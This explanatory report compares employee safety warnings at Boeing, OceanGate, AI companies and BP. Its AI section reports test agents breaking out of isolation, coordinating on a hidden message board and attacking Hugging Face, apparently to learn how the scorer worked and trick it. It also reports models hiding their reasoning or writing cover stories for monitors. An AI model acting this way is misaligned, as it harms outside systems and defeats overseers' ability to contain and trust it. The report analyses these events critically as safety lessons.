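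Boeing said it had looked into Pierson's concerns and that any link to the crashes was unfounded. For the Lion Air crash, the evidence supports Boeing. A repair firm in Florida had rebuilt the faulty sensor, and an airline mechanic had installed it the day before. For the Ethiopian crash, the country's investigators blamed the sensor failure on electrical faults dating from production, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) thought an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. In both crashes, the sensor failure became deadly because of MCAS, which Pierson's emails were not about.

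Pierson's warning could still be right even though it concerned something other than the cause of the crashes. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Renton had left out the bolts that held it. Nobody died, and a few weeks later a group of experts published a critical review of Boeing's safety culture. If Boeing had judged Pierson's warning only by whether it predicted the crashes, it would have missed a real problem in its factory.

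### David Lochridge's inspection of Titan

No regulator examined Titan's design, even indirectly. OceanGate planned for a Bahamian entity to own the submersible and for it to operate outside US waters. The company also labelled Titan a research vessel and called its paying passengers "mission specialists". According to The Maritime Executive, the NTSB concluded that this helped the company get around the Coast Guard's rules for passenger vessels.

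Titan's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with walls five inches thick and a titanium dome at each end. OceanGate designed it to reach 4,000 metres. Carbon fibre consists of many bonded layers, and manufacturing can leave gaps between them (voids) or areas where they have separated (delaminations). The pressure at depth may enlarge these flaws with each dive.

David Lochridge, an experienced submersible pilot, was OceanGate's director of marine operations. According to his account in later court filings, described by Business Insider, Rush had asked him to inspect the vessel. Lochridge asked his colleagues whether anyone had scanned the hull for flaws, and they told him that nobody had, but that sound sensors would detect problems during dives. According to the filing quoted by ABC13, he was met with hostility when he requested test results for the viewport, the window at the front, and he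 did not get them.

On 18 January 2018 Lochridge sent his findings to Rush, the chief operating officer and the directors of engineering, operations and human resources. In OceanGate's *Quality Inspection Report* (2018) he recorded visible voids and delaminations in pieces cut from the ends of the hull. He could not inspect the outside of the hull because the engineering department had already had it coated. He also objected that the manufacturer had certified the viewport to only 1,000 metres, a quarter of the intended depth.

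OceanGate called a meeting the next day, which lasted about two hours. The company gave its version in a later lawsuit against Lochridge, which is in the case documents of the US labour safety agency (OSHA (2023)). It stressed that Lochridge was not an engineer and that it had not hired him to do engineering work. It claimed that he refused to accept its lead engineer's assurance that acoustic monitoring and gradually deeper test dives would detect faults better than a scan. Rush finally asked Lochridge whether he could accept the company's plans. Lochridge said he could not, and that he would not authorise any crewed test without a scan, and OceanGate dismissed him.

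OceanGate's own account amounts to an admission that it fired the head of marine operations because he refused to authorise dives without a safety test. The question he had raised still needed an answer, though his lack of an engineering degree might have been a reason to ask an independent specialist about the scan. Tony Nissen, then the engineering director, later clashed with Rush as well. OceanGate dismissed him in 2019, after he stopped Titan from going to the Titanic that year.

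### The complaint and the lawsuit

On 6 February 2018 Lochridge asked OSHA for whistleblower protection. The agency opened a case under a law that protects seamen, and on 7 March its investigator told him that the Coast Guard had received notice of the complaint. The emails in the agency's file cover the next nine months (OSHA, 2018). Lochridge reported that OceanGate's director of human resources had resigned over the same safety concerns and would support his case.

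In mid-March OceanGate's lawyer sent Lochridge the papers for a lawsuit against him and his wife. The company demanded at least $23,767 and accused him of breaching confidentiality, misusing trade secrets and committing fraud. It alleged that he had "manufactured a reason to be fired" within weeks of obtaining permanent residence in the United States, for which the company had paid the legal fees. A Labor Department lawyer thought the suit might count as retaliation, because OceanGate cited his discussions with OSHA as a breach, but admitted some hesitation because of the company's version of the facts.

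Lochridge told OSHA in April that OceanGate was threatening to report him for immigration fraud unless he paid, dropped his complaint and had all copies of his inspection report destroyed. He received a court summons on 30 June. On 29 August the OSHA investigator wrote that he had not started on the case because he still had older complaints to finish.

In October the investigator requested a transcript of the dismissal meeting, but in November the two sides settled. OceanGate ended its lawsuit and Lochridge withdrew his complaint. OSHA insisted on a clause that left him free to testify to government investigators, then closed the case on 13 December, after ten months, without reaching a conclusion about whether OceanGate had retaliated.

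The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) criticised OSHA for failing to follow up the complaint properly. *Deadly Titan Submersible Implosion Was Preventable Disaster, Coast Guard Concludes* (Calfas, 2025) quotes the Coast Guard's view that "early intervention" might have led OceanGate to seek regulatory approval or abandon its Titanic dives. But OSHA was not solely responsible. Its case was about whether OceanGate had punished an employee, and it had no expertise in submersible hulls. The Coast Guard had that expertise and, by OSHA's account, had known of the complaint since March 2018.

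### OceanGate's public claims

The Coast Guard found that OceanGate's Rush had meanwhile tried to present Titan as indestructible, according to The Maritime Executive. Lochridge testified that he felt he was "a show pony" when the company put him on stage to give talks that lent it credibility, Fortune (2024) reported.

OceanGate had also advertised that Titan would meet or exceed the standards of DNV GL, an independent body that certifies ships and submersibles. In a letter addressed to the company on 27 March 2018, members of the Marine Technology Society, a professional association, objected that OceanGate apparently did not intend to follow DNV GL's certification process. They warned that the company's experimental approach could end in catastrophe.

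In a blog post the next year, OceanGate defended its refusal to seek certification. It argued that most accidents result from operator error, which certification does not prevent, and that bringing outsiders up to date on every innovation would slow progress. Neither argument addressed whether the hull was strong enough. The passengers' liability waivers stated that the vessel was experimental and that no regulator had approved it. This partly answers the allegation in Lochridge's filing, reported by Quality Magazine, that passengers would not learn of the experimental design. But a general warning of danger is less informative than being told that the director of marine operations had refused to authorise crewed dives.

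### Whether Lochridge had found the cause

Lochridge had inspected OceanGate's first hull, which the company scrapped after a pilot found a crack in it in 2019. The hull that imploded was the second, built in 2020. The Coast Guard concluded that the most likely cause was a failure of the carbon fibre or of a glue joint within the hull. It did not blame the viewport, the subject of Lochridge's most easily checked objection.

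However, his demand for a scan applied to both hulls. The shipping news site gCaptain reported that the NTSB found several anomalies in the second hull, and found that OceanGate had not tested Titan enough to know how strong it was. Lochridge had identified the practice that allowed such flaws to go undetected, though he had not predicted the one that killed five people.

The hull sensors, OceanGate's preferred safeguard, did produce a warning. People aboard Titan heard a loud bang as it surfaced from a dive in July 2022, and the sensors gave different readings on later dives, but the company kept diving. The NTSB later concluded that the hull had been damaged and that OceanGate had analysed the sensor data wrongly. The sensors could help only if somebody interpreted the readings correctly and had the authority to stop operations, and by 2022 the employees who had tried to stop dives no longer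 worked there.

In 2022 a contractor raised numerous safety concerns with an OceanGate director, who replied that the contractor had a bad attitude and lacked an explorer's mindset, LBC reported from the Coast Guard's findings. The Coast Guard concluded that OceanGate had used firings and the threat of firing to discourage staff and contractors from speaking up, according to CBS News. Investigators thought Rush would probably have faced criminal charges if he had lived, Michigan Public (2025) reported. In its public response, OceanGate did not contest the findings and said it had closed down its operations and cooperated with the investigation.

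| Warning | Recipient | Reply | Link to the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing simulator test, 2012: pilot took over ten seconds to respond to MCAS | Boeing's MAX programme; not the FAA | Boeing kept assuming a quick response | Direct |
| Boeing engineers' questions, 2015 and 2016: what if the single sensor fails? | Colleagues on the MAX programme | One wrong assurance that MCAS would shut down; design unchanged | Direct |
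| Boeing survey, November 2016: undue pressure on staff certifying for the FAA | Boeing | Certification went ahead in March 2017 | Indirect: weaker oversight |
| Pierson, June 2018 to February 2019: rushed work at the Renton factory | Campbell, then Muilenburg and the board | Production continued; Boeing denied any link to the crashes | Different weakness; possible role in the second sensor failure disputed |
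| Lochridge's report, January 2018: unscanned hull with signs of flaws; viewport certified to 1,000 metres | Rush and four other senior staff | Dismissal the next day | Hull: same weakness, in a later hull. Viewport: not the identified cause |
| Lochridge's complaint, February 2018: dismissal for raising safety concerns | OSHA, which notified the Coast Guard | Lawsuit by OceanGate; case closed after a settlement | A missed chance for outside intervention |
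| Contractor's concerns, 2022: numerous safety problems | An OceanGate director | Criticism of the contractor's attitude | No specific link established |

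## Warnings inside AI companies from 2024 to 2026

Employees of AI companies have warned about faults in particular tests, about how their employers weigh safety against speed, and about the technology itself. Outsiders can check a warning about a faulty test against records and later events. A warning that AI may one day kill everyone is much harder to check, and no single decision by a manager can resolve it. The most famous warnings from 2024 to 2026 were general, but the best-documented warning was about how OpenAI monitored its tests. The public learned of it only after the tests had gone wrong.

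### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. He wrote on X that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the team's other leader, left the same month. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including that of co-founder John Schulman.

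Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities, which are hard to measure, but in one case the company had committed to a figure by promising the superalignment team 20 per cent of its computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never got it.

The day after Leike left, the public learned that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit in April, refused to sign and told a journalist about the practice. Until then, outsiders might have assumed that former employees were silent because they were satisfied.

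In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to drop agreements that barred criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies to support open criticism and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. They did not allege a fault in any model. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough because those laws mostly cover illegal acts, and many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated.

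### The emails about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In late September, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, New York Times) reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack, worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models while testing what they could do.

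According to the full article, which DT Next carried, executives told the two employees that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The workers said OpenAI added no security measures. Staff had also asked about weaknesses in the software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. Two employees told the newspaper that managers dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly.

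Drew Pusateri, a spokesman for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took all reports seriously and had internal channels for raising safety issues. He acknowledged that it needed to improve its security faster, and said it had slowed some AI development. His reply, as the newspaper reported it, did not address the emails.

The reporters saw messages written before the attack, which are better evidence than later memories of being worried. But the article doesn't quote the emails or name the employees or executives. It also does not make clear whether the executives' answer comes from the messages or from the workers' memory of it, and the claim that nothing changed rests only on the workers' accounts. The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which the article disclosed. The lawsuit is a reason to read the article's framing with some care, but not a reason to doubt that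 the messages exist.

Named outside security researchers described a similar reception. In July 2026 the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, replied that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September, Patrick Wardle of the security and privacy non-profit Objective-See Foundation reported a serious flaw through OpenAI's official programme. He said the report languished until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company. Pusateri said OpenAI had acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers raised. These were ordinary software flaws, unrelated to monitoring tests, but in Wardle's case personal contact worked better than the formal route.

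### What OpenAI noticed before the attack

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran each agent, a model that works through a task on its own, on an isolated virtual computer with some safeguards switched off to measure its full ability. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to each other, but they found ways to reach both.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of advanced AI, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic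 scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI's technical report and the company's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), record what staff had noticed by then.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the incident of 5 July were still unaware of the board |
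| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network; staff traced it to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity crashed a shared service, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known routes; the tests resumed on 7 July |
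| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. In August it was still reviewing how its staff had detected and handled the problem.

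OpenAI's own findings support the two employees' concern. OpenAI argues in its technical report that the guardrails it uses on released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, and it has promised far more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. But a monitoring tool did raise an alarm two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the people on duty let the test continue. Better monitoring might have revealed more about what the agents were doing, but someone would still have had to decide that it was serious enough to stop the test.

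The link between the emails and the attack remains unproven. The newspaper gave no dates for the emails, so they may have come before or after the internal team's discovery in late May. Nobody has shown that the monitoring the employees wanted would have prevented the attack, and the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues could not settle the matter. They spent six days at OpenAI, and their terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, the company's own investigation and its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators said they had marked in the text any removal important to their conclusions.

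The Boeing engineers who asked about the single sensor had identified the part that later failed. As far as the public knows, the OpenAI employees had identified a missing safeguard but had not predicted how the agents would escape. The missing safeguard was still reason enough to challenge the official position, because a company that does not watch its tests closely cannot be sure they are contained.

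### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' reactions

Some researchers left without naming any fault. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in a letter that warned "the world is in peril". Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but did not say why he was leaving.

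Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 reached a much larger audience. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that could improve itself. He complained that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it operated under but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out, he did not call it fake.

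His post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares were due to vest and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere but has no bearing on whether he was right. Fortune (2026) observed that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023.

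It was not news to his colleagues either. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to others, according to a New York Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. Some staff then spoke out under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years at more than 10 per cent and wrote that "Jacob is correct here", according to Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. Safety researchers at OpenAI and staff at Google DeepMind made similar statements. Six of the dozen employees who spoke to the New York Times said that workers inside the companies had urged top executives to pause development until they had proper safeguards.

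If an employee says that nobody is watching a test, the company can add monitoring or explain why the existing monitoring is enough, and the employee can check whether it has done so. Coxon's charge is different because the remedy is an industry-wide slowdown, which no company can bring about alone. The Irish Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic also had to consider their planned stock-market listings, Chinese competitors and possible antitrust trouble. A general warning may still be correct, and someone who believes that no available safeguard is good enough has no more specific fault to report.

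Coxon challenged the official position when he said that both companies were behaving irresponsibly given the danger of AI. Employees who said only that AI was dangerous were agreeing with the companies' leaders, who had long said so in public.

Altman told OpenAI staff at a meeting that week that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. Coxon's post may have hastened both statements, but the attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed staff across the industry, and Amodei had called for regulation the year before.

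### Open letters and the influence of researchers

Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed several letters, including a "pacing the frontier" petition backed by more than 1,000 people. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, Axios, 2 October 2026) described a small group of elite researchers with unusual power over their employers. Such researchers are scarce, and the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep their best people.

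Curi gave examples of changes that staff say they helped bring about. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, abandoned plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI also backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. The company acknowledged a lot of internal debate, but said its policy positions ultimately depended on how quickly its technology was advancing. Sources close to the companies added that executives were also responding to a political backlash. That makes it hard to tell how much the researchers achieved themselves.

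These examples concern donations and laws, where a change of mind is public and does not delay a launch. They do not show that an engineer who objects to a particular test will fare better than the two who sent the emails. A company may give way to a famous researcher it cannot replace and still ignore a less prominent employee who knows about a fault. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

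### Robinson's criticism of OpenAI's culture

In October 2026 David Robinson published the essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*, he had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches.

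Robinson mainly criticized *iterative deployment*, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. He thought this had become too dangerous for systems that could cause irreversible harm. People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* quoted his call for AI companies to "run like nuclear power plants or busy airports", with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He also argued that people needed to look beyond specific rules or new laws and talk about culture.

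OpenAI replied that it made sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down.

The attack on Hugging Face, one of Robinson's examples, is good evidence that OpenAI took too little care with powerful systems, but weaker evidence against releasing products in stages, known as iterative deployment. The attack happened during testing, and the model mainly responsible was one that OpenAI never meant to release. The best argument for iterative deployment is that users find faults that testers miss, but they cannot find faults in a model that only the company's staff can use.

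His comparison with older industries also leaves out their regulators, who can refuse to license a plant or an aircraft. An AI company that copied those industries' planning without an outside regulator would be adopting only part of their safety system.

Robinson wrote that he should have stayed and fought for change, but that the pace of work had made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. If he was right, the pace that put pressure on the safety reports he oversaw also left the people who wrote them little time to question how the company worked.

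### Fears about unreleased models

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others thought the companies should stop training new models. Several employees of AI companies said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit before safety.

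A more specific claim from the sources was that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. This would undermine the monitoring of models' reasoning, a safeguard that OpenAI had promised to expand after the Hugging Face attack. A company or an outside tester could check the claim, but the article did not identify the models or the tests. More than two dozen sources are enough to show that the worry was not confined to a few people, but not to show what share of the two workforces held it, particularly since some of those Mills spoke to did not work for either company.

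OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," a claim the attack on Hugging Face supports.

Members of Congress responded to the report immediately. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

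### Testing the comparison with NASA and Boeing

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting towards failure as NASA and Boeing did. They find four mechanisms in the NASA and Boeing accidents and in the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and they think all four are now at work in AI development. The events of 2026 support some parts of this argument much better than others.

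*Structural secrecy*, Vaughan's term for the way dividing up work hides information, has the best support because the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. By the end of June, an internal team and the staff who answered an alert had both seen signs of the message board. The leaders who dealt with the incident of 5 July still did not know about the board, just as the launch constraint on Challenger's joints never reached Aldrich. Barkett and colleagues rely on the public departures of safety researchers, which are weaker evidence because a resignation shows disagreement but not whether information was passed on. The employees' warning about monitoring, however, did reach executives.

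OpenAI's executives reportedly answered that warning by giving the release schedule as their reason for going ahead. This fits *production pressure*, under which those who urge caution bear the burden of proof. But the executives had not necessarily come to see poor monitoring as normal. They may have understood the risk and accepted it to keep the release date. That would be closer to the calculated misconduct that Vaughan first suspected at NASA than to the sincere belief she later found there. Telling which it was would require the executives' full replies or their testimony.

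The case for *false assurance from prior success* is mostly inference. The paper argues that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter standards for the next, and it cites OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident in support. That report documents agents escaping from a test, but not managers treating earlier successes as proof of safety. The closest parallel is that testing continued after agents broke the rules in May and June without visible harm outside the company. But NASA formally accepted O-ring erosion, while OpenAI's account of the weeks before the attack describes no decision to accept forbidden internet access, and OpenAI staff blocked the routes they found in July.

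The last of the four mechanisms is the *erosion of independent oversight*, which Barkett and colleagues consider perhaps the most advanced. But "erosion" implies that oversight was once stronger, as it was in aviation. AI companies started with very little, so "absence" would be a better word. The remedy would be to build an outside authority, whereas in aviation the United States had to repair an existing one.

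Google, Meta and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that their models had escaped from tests and attacked other systems. This makes it more likely that pressures common to the industry were the cause. Kokotajlo, who now runs a research group on the future of AI, told the New York Times that the trouble was in some sense specific to OpenAI, which seemed to have had very poor security and sloppy training practices. But he added that other companies were not much better.

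Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof". Departures and rewritten safety frameworks could be expected from a company that is drifting, but also from one that is learning under difficult conditions. They also concede that AI developers are far more aware of the dangers than NASA or Boeing were, but argue that awareness is not enough while the organisation stays the same. OpenAI's record before July 2026 partly supports their argument. Few companies had written more about the risks of AI, yet it reportedly declined to add monitoring when two employees asked for it. After the attack, it went beyond awareness by pausing training and shelving a release.

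One of the paper's two proposals for gathering better evidence from AI companies is for researchers to compare successive versions of each company's safety framework, recording whether the rules became looser or stricter and after what kind of event. Loosening the rules after a rival's launch would suggest drift, while changing them in response to new safety findings would suggest learning. The events may be hard to separate, because a company can have an accident and face a rival's new model in the same month.

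The other proposal is to compare the accounts of staff who left and see whether they agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence than the paper suggests, since the employees who reacted to Coxon's post were already discussing their fears in shared group chats. People who leave in protest are also more likely to publish an account than people who are content with their employer. Objections that staff wrote down at the time, and the answers they received, would be better evidence because neither side could adjust them after an accident. The two employees' emails are a record of this kind, but the public knows of them only because someone showed them to a newspaper.

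## How to judge whether a safety culture is healthy

An assessor, such as a board member, regulator or outside evaluator, has to find objections like the two OpenAI employees' emails while the company can still act on them, and find out how managers answered. The assessor also has to test the company's description of its own culture, mostly by comparing it with evidence the company did not prepare for the assessment.

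### A procedure for an assessor

The best-known assessment of this kind followed an explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery in 2005. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to give the assessors funding, authority and full access to data, corporate records and employees. Assessors need such access to describe a company's culture as well as its policies. If the company withholds something, the assessor should say so in the published findings.

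The assessor starts with the official position and picks out claims specific enough to check, such as "The testing team signs off every model before release" rather than "Safety is our priority." To check the sign-off claim, the assessor can pull the records of recent releases, including raw test results, minutes and drafts of the system card. Comparing an early draft with the published version shows which warnings were removed. A removal may be justified, for example to correct an error or protect security details, so the assessor asks who made each change and why.

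The next step is an anonymous survey, run by an outsider who keeps the raw answers. Questions about events give better evidence than questions about feelings. An employee who likes the company may agree that people can speak freely, yet remember holding back a doubt about a test result last month. The assessor should break the results down by team and rank, because an average can hide the answers of the people who know most about a hazard. Suppose that 950 people in a company of 1,000 rate their freedom to object at 4.5 out of 5, while the 50 who test models for dangerous behaviour rate theirs at 2. The company's average is still almost 4.4. A separate score for a team of five may expose whoever complained, so the assessor can merge very small teams that do similar work and learn the details in interviews.

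The assessor, not the managers, should choose whom to interview, and should include people from directors to on-call staff, as well as contractors and former staff. Asking everyone about the same recent dispute makes their accounts comparable. The assessor may then find discrepancies that neither group could have reported alone, such as executives remembering a vigorous debate when engineers remember that somebody had already made the decision.

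The last step, following past objections to their outcome, takes the most time and is the most informative. An assessor might take 30 objections from the past two years. Some will come from the company's formal channel, but people also object in chat messages, comments on drafts and resignation letters. The assessor can also take the last five releases and look for anyone who argued against them. For each objection, the assessor records who received it, how long the answer took, whether the answer dealt with the evidence, what changed and what happened to the objector's career. The sample should include objections that turned out to be wrong, because if a company treats people well only when they are right, its staff learn to wait until they are certain.

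A healthy safety culture does not require any particular share of objections to succeed. If none of the 30 changed anything, the objections may have been poor or the managers may not have listened. An outside specialist can often tell which by reading the objections. If all 30 succeeded, the company may be recording only the easy ones. In the OpenAI case, an assessor would ask for the executives' complete reply to the two employees and the monitoring records from the following weeks, neither of which the public has seen.

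### Signs of a healthy culture and how to fake them

The signs below distinguish companies whose staff can change a decision from those whose staff repeat the official position. A company that knows what an assessor is looking for can imitate any of these signs, so the assessor needs a way to check each one.

| Sign | How a company can fake it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff at several levels can name a decision that an objection changed | Everyone repeats one celebrated story | Ask for three cases with dates, including one that cost time or money |
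| Bad news reaches the board unsoftened | Managers bury it in a thick pack of papers or add a soothing summary | Compare the engineer's original with the board's copy, and ask directors what they remember |
| Objectors receive answers that deal with their evidence | Managers send a courteous standard reply, or a long answer to a different point | Show the reply to the objector and to an outside specialist |
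| Leaders track the hazard that could do the most harm | Managers choose measures or assumptions that keep the results favourable | Ask when a measure last came out badly and what leaders did |
| Known problems stay fixed | Staff close them on paper | Inspect a sample, and look for the same finding in successive audits |
| Senior and junior staff describe recent disputes in similar terms | Managers coach staff in shared phrases | Ask about details, and interview leavers and contractors |
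| People who objected keep their standing | Leaders promote one famous dissenter | Compare the pay, ratings and departures of all known objectors with those of similar colleagues |
| A junior employee has delayed work over a doubt that proved unfounded, and suffered nothing for it | Leaders relabel a delay they wanted anyway as a safety pause | Find out who asked for the delay, what it cost and how that person fared |

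A delay over a doubt that proved unfounded is probably the hardest sign of a healthy safety culture to fake, because the company loses time and can't claim to have averted a disaster. Evidence that staff ask questions is much weaker, since Boeing's engineers felt free to ask about the 737 MAX's reliance on a single sensor and the company still didn't change the design.

Some of the fakes in the table have happened. Thiokol's list of reasons for closing the unsolved O-ring problem was a paper fix. Kroll and colleagues describe a case of changed assumptions at Silicon Valley Bank, where a stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The risk department responded by changing core assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. An assessor might have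 found the problem by asking when the model had last shown a bad result, but would have missed it by looking only at the revised model's results.

Kroll and colleagues also warn about documents that companies produce as "expensive but meaningless rituals", and about official critics. Experimenters have often told one team member to argue against the others, but this had limited effect when the dissent was insincere or colleagues saw it as a procedural exercise. A company's appointed critic may be equally ineffective without independence, access to information, protection from retaliation or influence over decisions. An assessor can test for all of these by asking the critic which decisions they learned about too late.

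### Texas City before the explosion

On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's Texas City refinery restarted a unit that made ingredients for petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without draining any, contrary to the start-up procedure. Faulty alarms and instruments failed to warn them that the tower was overfilling. The liquid shot out of a vent stack that BP's predecessors had installed in the 1950s and never connected to a flare, which would have burned off the vapour safely. An idling pickup truck probably ignited the cloud. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the equipment that overflowed, and injured 180 others.

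The refinery had been getting safer by the measure BP watched most closely, its injury rate. The 2004 rate was the lowest in the refinery's history, although three workers died there that year. An injury rate mostly reflects *personal safety*, the prevention of accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which usually hurt one person at a time. The explosion was a failure of *process safety*, the prevention of leaks, fires and explosions through sound design, maintenance, alarms and training. A refinery can improve its personal safety by making workers use handrails and hard hats while its alarms deteriorate. Major explosions are so rare that a refinery can have a good injury rate for years before one happens.

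The workers saw the refinery very differently. In late 2004 a consultancy called the Telos Group surveyed more than 1,000 people there and interviewed many of them. In January 2005, about two months before the explosion, it reported that staff had an exceptional fear of catastrophe. The consultants wrote that they had never seen a site where so many hourly workers felt they could die that day.

The workers had reasons for the fear they reported in the survey, and the consultants had other sites to compare it with, although the survey did not measure risk or show which unit would explode. The Chemical Safety Board counted 23 deaths at the refinery in the 30 years before the disaster. It found much of the equipment in disrepair, yet BP had set targets to cut the budget by 25 per cent in 1999 and by another 25 per cent in 2005. An assessor who saw a record-low injury rate alongside widespread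 fear should have asked what the injury rate and the survey each measured. Answering that question would have led the assessor to the alarms, the overdue repairs and the old vent stack.

The refinery's managers deserve some credit for commissioning a survey that could embarrass them, and two months was a short time to repair a large refinery. But the board concluded that warning signs had been present for several years and that company officials had not intervened effectively.

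OSHA, the US labour safety agency that regulated BP, also gave too little attention to rare catastrophes because it concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates. It had inspected Texas City several times, mainly after deaths, without recognising that a disaster was likely. After the explosion it found 301 violations of the most serious kind and fined BP $21 million.

### How the Baker Panel examined BP

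BP paid for the inquiry that the Chemical Safety Board had urged. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) is known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, James Baker, a former US secretary of state. Its 11 members included a union safety official, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a specialist in system safety and former executives of other companies.

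The panel studied all five of BP's US refineries, including Texas City. It visited them, held public meetings in the surrounding towns, and interviewed refinery staff and corporate managers. Technical consultants examined how each site controlled its hazards. The panel also surveyed the workforce, reviewed documents, heard regular briefings from BP, and met other companies to learn how they managed the same dangers. Using several methods made it harder for any one group to determine the result. For example, the panel could check a rehearsed briefing from head office against what the consultants saw at the refineries.

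The panel found that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" its improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety. Managers combined the refineries' figures as reports moved up through the company, so the formal reports that reached BP's refining and marketing business no longer showed how any single refinery was performing. The panel could not say whether executives never received the warning signs from particular sites or received them and failed to respond effectively. It described a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they worked.

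BP also audited its refineries, but the audits mostly checked whether the required procedures existed and met the law, not whether they made the refineries safer. The panel found the same faults in successive audits, particularly overdue inspections and tests of equipment. It thought staff probably under-reported near misses. Head office had launched so many well-meant initiatives that the panel worried about "initiative overload". Any company that responds to a critical assessment with many new programmes runs the same risk.

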